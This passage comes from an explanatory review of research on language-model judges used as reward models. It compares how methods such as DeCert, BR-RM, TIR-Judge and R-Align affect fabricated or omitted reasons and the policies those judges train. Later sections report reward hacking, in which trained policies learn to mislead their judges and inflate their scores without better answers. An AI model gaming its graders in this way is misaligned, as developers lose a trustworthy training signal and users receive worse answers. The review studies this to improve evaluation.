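Removing the false claim would raise the total to 0.76, while leaving out the wrong conversion instead would lower it to 0.32. The false claim lowers the total only slightly because completeness has a small weight, whereas a fabrication can leave average precision unchanged.

Unfortunately, the formulas also reward a judge for addressing every criterion, even when one fact should settle the case. An entirely true rationale that named only the conversion error would score 1 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 0.40 for decision support, or 0.58 in total. DeCert would rank it below the longer rationale with the fabrication.

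### Training on judgments that are all correct

DeCert turns these scores into training pairs. For each case, Sun and colleagues sampled three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If the verdicts differed, they paired the best judgment with the worst, using a formula that always ranks a right verdict above a wrong one. If all the verdicts were right, they paired the judgments with the highest and lowest rationale scores, provided the scores differed by more than 0.25. They discarded cases where every verdict was wrong.

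One of these all-correct pairs came from the light question. The rationale that called five minutes "factually correct" scored 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 1.00 for decision support, or 0.49 overall. Another rationale identified the conversion error and scored 0.98.

The judge was first trained to imitate the highest-scoring judgments, then trained on the pairs with DPO, which Think-J also used. The table compares it with judges trained on examples from the same source data selected by verdict alone. JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it is right whichever response comes first.

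| Judge and benchmark | Verdict only | DeCert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 48.3 | 52.0 |

The gains are consistently about three to four points. Sun and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge on the same benchmarks. It scored 72.8 and 48.6, below their Qwen judge, even though R-Align is trained with reference explanations.

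It is less clear how much the scoring itself contributed. Adding the all-correct pairs to verdict-only training raised the share of RM-Bench cases that the Llama judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%, but it also gave the judge more data. With an ordinary average in place of the geometric mean, the share was only 43.0%. The two averages differ by only two to five points in detecting planted errors, so the ten-point difference in the trained judge is surprising. Repeated training runs would show how much of it is chance.

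The reasons also improved with training. Non sequiturs fell from 21.5% of reasons to 3.3%, and single-sided praise fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. Generic claims that one answer is more correct, made without concrete evidence, fell only from 35.0% to 25.1%.

These figures don't separate the effect of the scoring from that of imitating GPT-4o. A comparison with human explanations separates them better. Average precision against the human lists was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the all-correct pairs and 0.262 with them. DeCert didn't train on those lists, so the increase is good evidence that the judge learned to mention more of what people consider important.

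### Who checks the checker?

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, points out that a checker's errors become part of the behaviour of the model trained with it, so a judge can learn bad habits from a flawed checker.

The list of issues is DeCert's weakest part. On 500 cases annotated by people, GPT-4o-mini found only 29.3% of the issues the annotators had identified, and 31.7% of the issues it listed matched theirs. GPT-4o, at almost 17 times the price, found 29.9%. If the model that writes the list misses the decisive fact, the judge can miss it too without losing any coverage. Some of the extra issues may be valid ones the annotators missed, but others probably teach the judge to raise matters that people consider unimportant.

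DeCert's combined score also misses some errors and penalises some sound reasoning. In the test with planted errors, it detected 89.5% of the fabrications but only 67.4% of the omissions. The score dropped noticeably in 16.5% of cases when a true remark about a strength of the losing answer was added, and in 20.5% when true but irrelevant details were added. A judge trained on these scores could therefore learn to leave out some true points in the losing answer's favour.

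Models that check whether one text supports another are not fully reliable either. Mikhailov and colleagues used one to infer which answer a rationale favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, human readers said the rationale supported that verdict 16.5 percentage points more often than the checker did, so the checker made the judges look less consistent than they were. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of model to test whether claims are sound, though they ask it a different question.

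Independent human grading is the obvious safeguard, and Shao and colleagues used experts to train their meta-verifier. But for open-ended comparisons, people would have to check each claim and look for omissions, which would bring back much of the expense these methods are meant to avoid.

### Do the reasons follow the evidence?

Sun and colleagues also ran the earlier test with edited answers on the trained judges. This test doesn't rely on the three scores. They counted both the rationales that repeated the old claim and those that updated their assessment. For example, if an editor corrected B's conversion in the light question, the judge should stop criticising it.

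| Judge | Updated its assessment | Repeated the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 64.5% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeCert | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 87.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeCert | 93.4% | 7.3% |

For untrained Qwen3-8B, the two rates add up to more than 100%, so some rationales must have both mentioned the change and repeated the old claim. Training made this kind of fabrication much less common in both models. But Sun and colleagues don't give results for a judge trained only on verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from training in general.

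The test shows that the written reasons depend on the content of the answers, but not that the verdict depends on the reasons. A judge could prefer an answer for its length, then read both answers carefully and write an accurate case for its choice. That rationale would change whenever the facts changed but would still be unfaithful. When Tapwal and colleagues changed only the labels on two summaries, they had found signs of reasons written to fit a verdict.

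Decision support also doesn't show whether the reasons caused the verdict, because it measures only whether they justify it. Sun and colleagues accept that their results don't establish faithfulness.

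## Does a prescribed judging procedure, or access to tools, reduce the errors?

A prescribed procedure can make a judge's verdicts more accurate, but researchers have rarely checked whether it also improves the reasons the judge gives. Most judges trained to follow a procedure still learn only from the verdict. Running code prevents some fabrications, such as false counts and wrong calculations, but helps little with facts about the world. In one study, small models that wrote down their evidence before scoring were much less swayed by irrelevant labels, mainly because they declared more ties.

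### Picking a few criteria, then rereading

Jiao and colleagues designed their judge, BR-RM (for "branch-and-rethink"), to counter judgment diffusion by focusing on a few criteria. In the first turn, it picks one to three and lists any serious faults it suspects in each answer, or writes "None identified". Jiao and colleagues mention nine criteria, but their published prompt lists eight: factual accuracy, precision in calculation, logic, whether code works, safety, completeness, following instructions and clarity.

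In the second turn, the judge rereads both answers alongside its notes. Its instructions also rank the criteria for each kind of task. For factual and technical questions, correctness comes first, then method, then presentation. For creative writing, the user's intent comes first.

In the paper's example, a user wants a C++ function that takes a list of numbers and returns, in order, those without an even digit. The judge picks three criteria and finds no serious fault in either answer. On rereading in the second turn, it prefers the first answer because that answer's test program is ready to run, while the other's is commented out. This is a concrete reason for a slight preference, but the example doesn't show the judge catching an error in the second turn.

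The reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 10\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ penalizes output without the required layout, and $R_{\text{verdict}}$ penalizes a wrong verdict when the layout is right. A judgment earns −100 if its layout is wrong, −10 if only its verdict is wrong, and 0 if both are right. The format penalty is so large that it can lead GRPO to reinforce a wrong verdict. If six of eight judgments are right, one has a wrong verdict and one is malformed, the average reward is −13.75. The wrong verdict's −10 is above that average, so GRPO slightly reinforces it.

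BR-RM's procedure directs the model's attention, but its training does not penalize fabrication, because neither part of the reward depends on whether the suspected faults exist.

### How much does the second turn add?

Jiao and colleagues trained several versions of the judge. The table gives each version's average score on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Version | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
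|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Both steps in a single turn | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Two turns, without picking criteria | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| First turn only | 80.0 | 81.7 |

Dropping the second turn lowers performance by about 2.5 points. Jiao and colleagues explain that without it, the judge gives too much weight to small flaws from its first pass. But doing both steps in a single turn lowers performance by only about one point, so most of the benefit comes from reconsidering the flaws, even within the same turn. A second look without chosen criteria did worse than a single turn with them.

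The procedure also accounts for only part of BR-RM's lead over older judges. The single-turn version of BR-RM nearly matches RRM-32B's average of 81.7 with a quarter of the parameters. The newer starting model, Qwen3, and the training data probably explain much of the rest. The 8-billion-parameter BR-RM takes 9.5 seconds per case, compared with 10.3 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge and a quarter of a second for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

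When Jiao and colleagues removed the format check, the judge took shortcuts, such as skipping the intended reasoning and writing little more than the answer. Its average score fell by only 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger. They don't report how often this happened, but the small loss suggests that many verdicts didn't depend on the full written procedure. They also tried rewarding the first turn separately, based on how much it improved the final reward, but this signal was rare and erratic, and the average scores fell to 77.2 and 79.9.

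### When the first choice is wrong

The judge's choice of criteria can cause an omission. If it picks clarity and completeness for a medical question, it may never note a false symptom. It still has both answers in the second turn and could notice the error then, but its instructions are to apply the ranking to the faults it has already listed.

A fixed list of criteria can also omit a relevant one. In the earlier case of the user who froze during a presentation, the reference explanation named empathy as the deciding factor, but none of the eight criteria covers empathy. The judge would have to raise it under another heading or in the second turn.

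On RM-Bench, the judge picked 2.5 criteria per case on average. It picked "implementation capability" in 94% of code cases and "safety awareness" in 91% of safety cases, so its choices usually suit the broad type of task. These figures don't show how often it left out the criterion that should have decided a particular case.

### Criteria and plans the judge writes itself

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their own judging criteria, so they aren't limited to a fixed list. EvalPlanner (Saha et al., 2025) plans its assessment and then carries it out. According to Jiao and colleagues, its plans are entirely open-ended, and it is trained through repeated rounds of DPO.

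EvalPlanner scored 93.8 on RewardBench and 82.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 92.1 and 85.9 for the larger version of BR-RM. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, EvalPlanner was right 84.3% of the time and BR-RM 77.6%. On the easy pairs, BR-RM led by 92.0% to 81.1%. An open-ended plan may make a judge less swayed by style, but EvalPlanner also has five times as many parameters and a different starting model, so this comparison can't show whether the plan made the difference.

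These scores measure only verdicts. Lai and colleagues found high spurious correctness in RM-R1, so writing a rubric first doesn't guarantee sound reasons. It may still help, but nobody has compared the rationales of the same judge trained with and without rubrics.

In RM-R1's prompt, Chen and colleagues tell the judge to put direct quotations from each answer between special tags. This could help to catch fabrications, because a program could compare the quotations with the answers word for word, but the reward does not depend on them. Such a check would also not catch a rubric chosen to fit a superficial difference, the problem that *RightDiff* describes.

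### A judge that compares its own analyses

Another approach is to train the judge to assess its own reasoning. In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model both to choose the better of two answers and to choose the better of two analyses of those answers.

For the second task, they take pairs from HelpSteer3 where the untrained model reached both right and wrong verdicts in eight attempts. They match one analysis that led to the right verdict with one that led to the wrong verdict and label the first as better. The training set for the smallest model has 13,692 ordinary comparisons and 3,420 comparisons of analyses.

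When judging a new case, the model works in several steps:

1. It writes eight analyses, each with a verdict.
2. A program finds the analysis in which the model was most confident, called the *anchor*.
3. The model compares each of the other seven with the anchor.
4. Those it prefers to the anchor vote on the final verdict. If none wins or the vote is tied, the anchor votes too.

The confidence score is the average log-probability of the least likely 10% of tokens, so it is more sensitive to isolated improbable tokens than ReasonGRM's $R^*$, which averages over all tokens. In the earlier example of one improbable token among 100, this score would fall from −0.11 to −0.56. Like $R^*$, it can still be high for text that is fluent but false.

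The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. It also gives the share of cases on five benchmarks that the judge got right with the answers in both orders.

| Version | 4B, accuracy | 4B, both orders | 8B, accuracy | 8B, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.7 | 54.3 | 75.1 | 59.8 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 73.5 | 59.7 | 76.1 | 61.0 |
| Also trained to compare analyses | 75.2 | 61.7 | 76.6 | 62.5 |
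| Also compares analyses when judging | 76.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 63.7 |

The extra training helps even when the amount of data is held constant. On two of the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 80.3 with the mixed data and 79.1 with the same number of ordinary comparisons. Comparing analyses during judging raised the average to 81.9. When Qin and colleagues replaced the preferred analyses with the same number of randomly chosen ones, the average fell to 80.9, so the model's own selection added about one point.

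Relying on confidence alone, by using only the anchor's verdict, scored 77.8, below the 80.3 from a single ordinary judgment by the same model. Part of this drop may come from the more random sampling used to write the eight analyses, but the result is still a reason for caution about methods that treat confidence as a sign of good reasoning.

Qin and colleagues say their training supervises the analysis itself and reduces the risk of rewarding after-the-fact justifications. This is only partly convincing, because the label for each analysis comes entirely from its verdict, as in Think-J. HelpSteer3 includes human explanations that could have served as a check, but the method doesn't use them.

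In an example from Qin and colleagues, a user asks for succinct replies. Both answers promise to be brief, but the second adds, "How can I assist you today?" The anchor rates the first higher because the question may be unnecessary. The model then favours an analysis that praises the second answer's "proactive engagement", which leads to the verdict in the label. That analysis is no more accurate than the other and arguably gives less weight to the user's request. Qin and colleagues didn't grade the analyses against human reasons, so their results don't show whether fabrications or omissions became rarer.

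### Running code instead of guessing

A tool gives the judge information that doesn't depend on its own reasoning. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge to write short Python programs, run them and use the results in its assessment.

In one TIR-Judge example, a user asks for a letter to a friend, written all in capitals and containing the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge writes a program that counts 58 Os in answer A and 60 in answer B. Both meet the minimum, but the program also finds lower-case text in B, so TIR-Judge rightly chooses A. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge started from, counts by reading. It finds one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and arrives at totals of 23 for A and 20 for B. It also wrongly writes that B is entirely in capitals, then chooses B for having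 more Os, although its own totals give A more.

The training reward is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times (0.1 + 0.9\,T)$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $T$ is 1 if the output has the right format and any code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 otherwise. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, the judge gets the full reward only if it uses no code. The reward doesn't depend on whether a program tests anything relevant or whether the judge reports its output correctly.

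One version of TIR-Judge first imitated about 10,000 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, alternated between reinforcement learning and imitating its own successful attempts. The table gives accuracy on pairs of answers from the Correctness part of the PPE benchmark, where the better answer can be verified.

| Judge | Following instructions | Maths | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
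| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 80.2 | 57.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | 60.8 | 85.2 | 54.3 | 72.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | 80.8 | 94.0 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| RRM-32B, no code | 60.2 | 94.3 | 72.8 | 80.5 |

Giving a model a tool without further training helps little and can lower its accuracy. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 61.3% to 52.5% when it could run code. After training, the largest gain was in instruction following, where many instructions set limits that a program can check by counting. RRM-32B, a larger judge that only writes text, did about as well as the trained model in maths and better on code, but far worse on instruction following.

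Some of TIR-Judge's improvement comes from training in general. To isolate the effect of the tool, Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data but without letting it use code. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instructions, while the text-only version did slightly better on chat and safety.

### What can't a program check?

A judge that can run code can use it to check claims that depend on counting, calculating or running something. It could have counted the characters in the advertisements or converted the light's travel time into hours. In the futurize case, running the recommended command would have shown whether the option existed, if the judge had the program installed.

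Code alone can't establish whether vision loss is typical of sickle-cell disease. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 66.0%, barely above the 65.4% of untrained Qwen3-8B. In another test, where judges picked the best of several answers, it scored 84.1% on maths to Claude Opus 4's 74.9%, but only 64.8% on facts to Claude's 82.7%.

Web search is the obvious remedy for missing facts. Findeis and colleagues (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, gave judges both web search and code execution and found gains that depended on the task. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the right source helped judges considerably, so search could reduce errors, but irrelevant results could lead to new fabrications.

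A tool is also less useful against omission, because the judge must first think of the check. If the judge overlooks a user's "count limit 100" for an advertisement, it won't write a program to check the length. Even if it does, the program can count characters and words but can't determine which the user meant. Xu and colleagues measured verdicts and code errors, but not how many false or missing reasons remained in the rationales.

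### Writing the evidence before the verdict

Developers can also change the judging procedure by changing the prompt, without any training. Tapwal and colleagues tried two such prompts in their experiments with misleading labels. *Criteria prompting* tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. *Proof-Before-Preference* has the judge write notes on the same four criteria and cite the exact passages that support them. The judge may not add evidence after that. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and adds up the scores.

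The table gives the range across the five small judges.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Criteria prompting | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels, out of 1,000 | 0 | 710–840 | 824–937 |
| Choices of the summary with the language-model label, out of 1,000 | 750–1,000 | 660–920 | 39–90 |
| Verdicts changed after the researchers corrected swapped labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
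| Shift towards a padded summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations with language matching the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Criteria prompting worked well only when nothing misled the judge. When the summaries had no labels, Gemma-2-9B declared 840 ties, which is reasonable because people also rated the summaries as nearly equal. With labels, it declared only 215 ties and chose the summary labeled as coming from a language model 680 times. Padding and a more confident tone also swayed judges more under criteria prompting than under the plain prompt. Tapwal and colleagues attribute the effect of tone to criteria such as fluency, which reward assertive writing. A criterion can evidently let the judge justify a preference that has little to do with quality.

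Proof-Before-Preference made the judges much more stable, but mostly by leading them to declare ties. A judge that declared every pair a tie would look perfectly stable in the label tests. Because most of the pairs were paraphrases with no real difference in quality, these tests can't show whether the method helps a judge notice a decisive error. A tie also does little to help a developer who needs to know which of two answers to reinforce.

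The judge could see the labels while writing its notes, so the labels may have influenced its choice of evidence. The published prompt also puts all the steps into one set of instructions, so it's unclear whether anything besides the wording kept the notes fixed. Tapwal and colleagues didn't check the notes for truth or completeness. Exact citations would let a program detect invented quotations, but someone would still have to read the source to find a decisive passage that the judge never cited.

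## Do sounder reasons make a judge better at training other models?

Training a judge to give sounder reasons usually makes it better at training other models, but the gains are modest. Policies scored about two points higher on average across eight benchmarks in one study, and seven points higher on creative writing in another. The evidence that the better reasons caused these gains is weaker, because the comparisons cover few judges and policies can raise some scores by misleading the models that grade them. In one experiment, judges that wrote no reasons did better than judges that reasoned.

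### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Lai and colleagues used two existing judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train copies of the same policy. The judges' accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points on three fixed test sets: HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. Based on these scores, a developer would have no reason to expect different policies.

The policy was Qwen3-8B. A third model had written a reference answer to every prompt, and the judge compared the policy's answer with it. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer exceeded the reference's length by more than a set limit, which fell gradually from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones.

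The reward rose steadily with both judges, so it gave no sign that one run was failing. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of conversation, science, maths, programming and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons, since RRM-32B had much higher spurious correctness than Qwen3-14B. This is plausible, but a single pair of judges can't establish it, because RRM-32B is also more than twice as large, started from a different model and was trained differently.

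### How a policy learns a judge's shortcuts

The policy receives only the +1 or −1, not the judge's rationale, so bad reasons can't harm it directly. But they may reveal what the judge's verdicts depend on.

In the earlier case of the frozen presentation, the judge correctly preferred the comforting answer, but only because it had a bulleted list. If the judge prefers lists whatever they contain, a policy could earn +1 by turning the cold explanation of the amygdala into bullet points. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so lists would become more common, and comforting the user would not affect the reward.

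This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to developers compressing many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one score. Surface features that often accompany good answers affect that score, and a policy can usually add them more easily than improve its reasoning, so training amplifies them.

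A fixed test set may not reveal that a judge relies on neat lists, because the answers in it come from models other than the policy being trained. In those answers, lists may often accompany better content, so the judge still scores well. Once the policy has learned to use lists everywhere, they no longer indicate quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues more generally that accuracy on one set of answers doesn't guarantee good judgment after training has changed the answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains.

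A judge's omissions and fabrications could affect the policy it trains differently. If the judge consistently fails to check facts, the policy isn't penalized for false statements. If the judge invents errors at random, the reward mostly becomes noisier, but regularly inventing errors in one kind of answer would steer the policy away from that kind of answer. These effects remain untested, because Lai and colleagues' measure of faulty reasons combines omissions and fabrications.

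They also do not identify which features the policy exploited under RRM-32B. The length limit makes very long answers an unlikely explanation. Their account assumes that the judge's stated reasons resemble the real basis of its verdicts, but experiments with misleading labels give some cause to doubt this.

### Policies trained with R-Align judges

In a better-controlled comparison, Lai and colleagues trained two judges from each starting model on the same data, one with the verdict-only reward and one with R-Align. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores before and after training.

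| Test | Before training | 8B judge, verdict only | 8B judge, R-Align | 14B judge, verdict only | 14B judge, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.6 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
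| WildBench (general requests) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (general requests) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

The R-Align judges produced better policies on average at both sizes. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the R-Align judge's policy scored 2.1 points higher, even though the two judges differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on the three reward-model test sets. Better verdicts on those sets therefore can't easily explain the improvement.

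The gains were uneven, with WildBench and Arena-Hard accounting for about two-thirds of the net gain with the smaller judge and almost half with the larger one. In maths and science, R-Align mainly reduced the drop in scores during training. For instance, the policy's AIME 2025 score fell from 67.6 to 58.3 with the smaller verdict-only judge, but only to 64.2 with the R-Align judge.

R-Align did worse on some tests. With the smaller judge, the policy trained using R-Align scored 26.9 on IFBench, compared with 30.3 for the policy trained using the verdict-only judge and 32.0 before training. It also did worse on MultiChallenge. With the larger judge, R-Align was slightly behind in programming and level on IFBench. Lai and colleagues don't explain the drop in instruction following, which would matter more to many developers than a small rise in the average.

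Surprisingly, untrained judges worked about as well as judges trained only on verdicts. With the original Qwen3-8B as judge, the policy averaged 58.1, slightly higher than with the verdict-trained version. With the original Qwen3-14B, it averaged 59.1, compared with 59.4 after verdict-only training. Verdict-only training had made the smaller judge clearly more accurate on RewardBench 2, but it did not raise the policy's average score.

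The paper doesn't report repeated training runs or margins of error for these scores, so differences of half a point may well be due to chance. R-Align's two-point advantage is more convincing because it appeared at both model sizes, but that is still only two comparisons.

### Does fidelity predict the policy's quality?

Lai and colleagues compared each judge's test scores with the average score of the policy it trained. Fidelity, the share of cases in which both the verdict and the rationale pass, correlated with the policy's average score at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the test set. The correlations for accuracy were only 0.22 to 0.38.

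These figures are based on seven judges: the two original Qwen3 models, the four judges trained from them, and RRM-32B. Together, the published correlations imply that the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8, roughly a point above its starting score. The correlations for the other six judges show that RRM-32B has a large effect on the comparison.

| Test set | Accuracy, all seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
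|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Without RRM-32B, accuracy also predicts policy quality fairly well. Fidelity still does better on all three test sets, but by much less. The claim that accuracy is a poor predictor therefore depends mostly on a single judge, RRM-32B, which was accurate but trained a poor policy. That case is important because developers need to avoid such judges.

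Even with all seven judges, the correlations are very uncertain. On HelpSteer3, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. These intervals assume the judges are independent, but six of them come from only two starting models, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Small changes in fidelity didn't predict small changes in the policy. On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training had slightly raised the smaller judge's fidelity, but the policy's average fell slightly with that judge. The same training had lowered the larger judge's fidelity, yet the policy's average rose slightly with it. The results from the seven judges are reasonable grounds for avoiding a judge with very low fidelity, but not for choosing between two similar judges by a few points of fidelity.

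### Creative writing and hard prompts

Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency, tested their judges on a larger policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it some basic training in following instructions, then trained it for 90 steps of GRPO with either their verdict-only judge or the one also rewarded for matching human reasons.

The policies were tested on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The ranges are the paper's confidence intervals.

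| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a judge | 12.6 (11.0–13.9) | 41.1 (38.8–43.3) |
| Verdict-only judge | 19.1 (17.5–20.9) | 62.0 (60.3–63.6) |
| Judge also rewarded for its reasons | 21.2 (19.6–23.4) | 69.1 (67.5–71.0) |

Training with the better-reasoned judge clearly raised the creative writing score, from 62.00 to 69.08. The score on hard prompts rose from 19.10 to 21.22, but the intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. The comparison used one training run per judge, so training the policies again might change the size of either gap.

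Wang and colleagues think the gain was larger on creative writing because those prompts often contain implicit constraints, such as elements a story must include or a strict word limit. A judge that ignores these constraints lets the policy ignore them too. This explanation fits the results for the verdict-only judge, whose reasons came to match the experts' much less on creative writing. But Wang and colleagues didn't count how often each policy broke a constraint, which would have tested the idea directly.

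Their better-reasoned judge also gave more accurate verdicts than the verdict-only judge, which may explain some or all of the policy's improvement. In this respect, R-Align's smaller judges are better evidence that sound reasons help, although the policy improved less.

Li and colleagues found a similar result in October 2026. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with each of several judges, and the policy trained with their EnGRICH judge did best on all three tests. This judge, too, was both more accurate and better at explaining its verdicts than the others.

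### Learning to reason from a stronger judge

In a controlled study from March 2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues examined several parts of judge training separately. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. They then used those judges to train policies, and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. Using one reference throughout made the comparison consistent, but it measured success by that model's standards instead of people's.

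Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Others learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning on the scores. A third group also reasoned, but learned from the scores alone. The table shows how well some of these judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test (100 is perfect) and how the reference judge's ratings of their policies changed.

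| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
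| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

All these judges eventually gave very high scores to the policies they trained, so the training reward could not be used to identify which policies the reference judge would rate poorly. Agreement on the fixed test was also a poor predictor. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only one of them produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the reference judge rated its policies poorly.

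Giving judges the reference judge's rubrics was not enough. They also needed access to its reasoning. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that imitated short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, trained policies with more severe reward hacking than judges that wrote about 200 tokens. Judges that wrote almost 1,000 tokens did best overall.

This is evidence against training judges on verdicts or scores alone, since the two groups of reasoning judges differed mainly in whether they had reasoning to imitate. But Liu and colleagues didn't grade the rationales, so their results don't show that the successful judges fabricated or omitted fewer facts. Those judges may have done well partly because they learned to reason like the model that later rated the policies they trained.

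### Higher scores from misled judges

Liu and colleagues read the highly rated policies' answers and found that the policies had learned to mislead their judges, so the high ratings did not mean that the answers served users well. The policies also misled the reference judge, even after the researchers changed its instructions to guard against the problem.

The effect also carried over to GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 graded the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6%, about level with the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning judges had therefore trained policies that scored higher with several judges without being reliably better.

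This weakens any conclusion that rests on Arena-Hard alone, including Wang and colleagues' creative-writing result, but it doesn't show that their policy misled anyone. They trained for only 90 steps, whereas in Liu and colleagues' main experiment the reference judge's ratings began to rise rapidly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Human ratings of the two policies' stories would help settle the question. R-Align's results are somewhat safer because its gains also include maths and science tests with known answers.

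*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) studied the same general problem with small models and maths problems. Across 12 pairings of a judge and a policy, the policies' true accuracy stayed about the same or fell, while judges accepted more of their answers in every pairing where Wang measured this. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply. These judges answered only yes or no, so the experiment didn't test whether written reasons would help.

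### When judges without reasons did better

Another October 2026 study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), found the opposite of Liu and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues trained judges to compare stories. Their reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from readers' votes on Reddit, labelled pairs of stories, and they used these labels to train smaller judges in two ways. One group learned by imitation to give only a verdict. The other wrote reasoning first and learned through GRPO, with a reward that in effect depended only on the verdict.

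The reasoning judges agreed with the reference on fixed pairs more often than the judges without reasoning did, at every size. But policies trained with the judges without reasoning reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. The confidence interval for the lead excluded zero in five of the eight settings.

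A more accurate version of the same reasoning judge can also train a weaker policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the stronger policy. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that a judge may learn reasoning that gives the right labels on its training data but becomes unreliable once the policy's answers change. They did not grade the judge's reasoning.

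In both studies, learning to reason from verdicts or scores alone did not make a judge reliable for training other models. Judges that didn't reason failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments but did well in Raychev and colleagues'. Perhaps judges do better when they work like the reference judge. Liu and colleagues' reference judge reasoned before scoring, as did the judges that succeeded in their study. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge gave its verdict immediately, as did the judges that did better in theirs.

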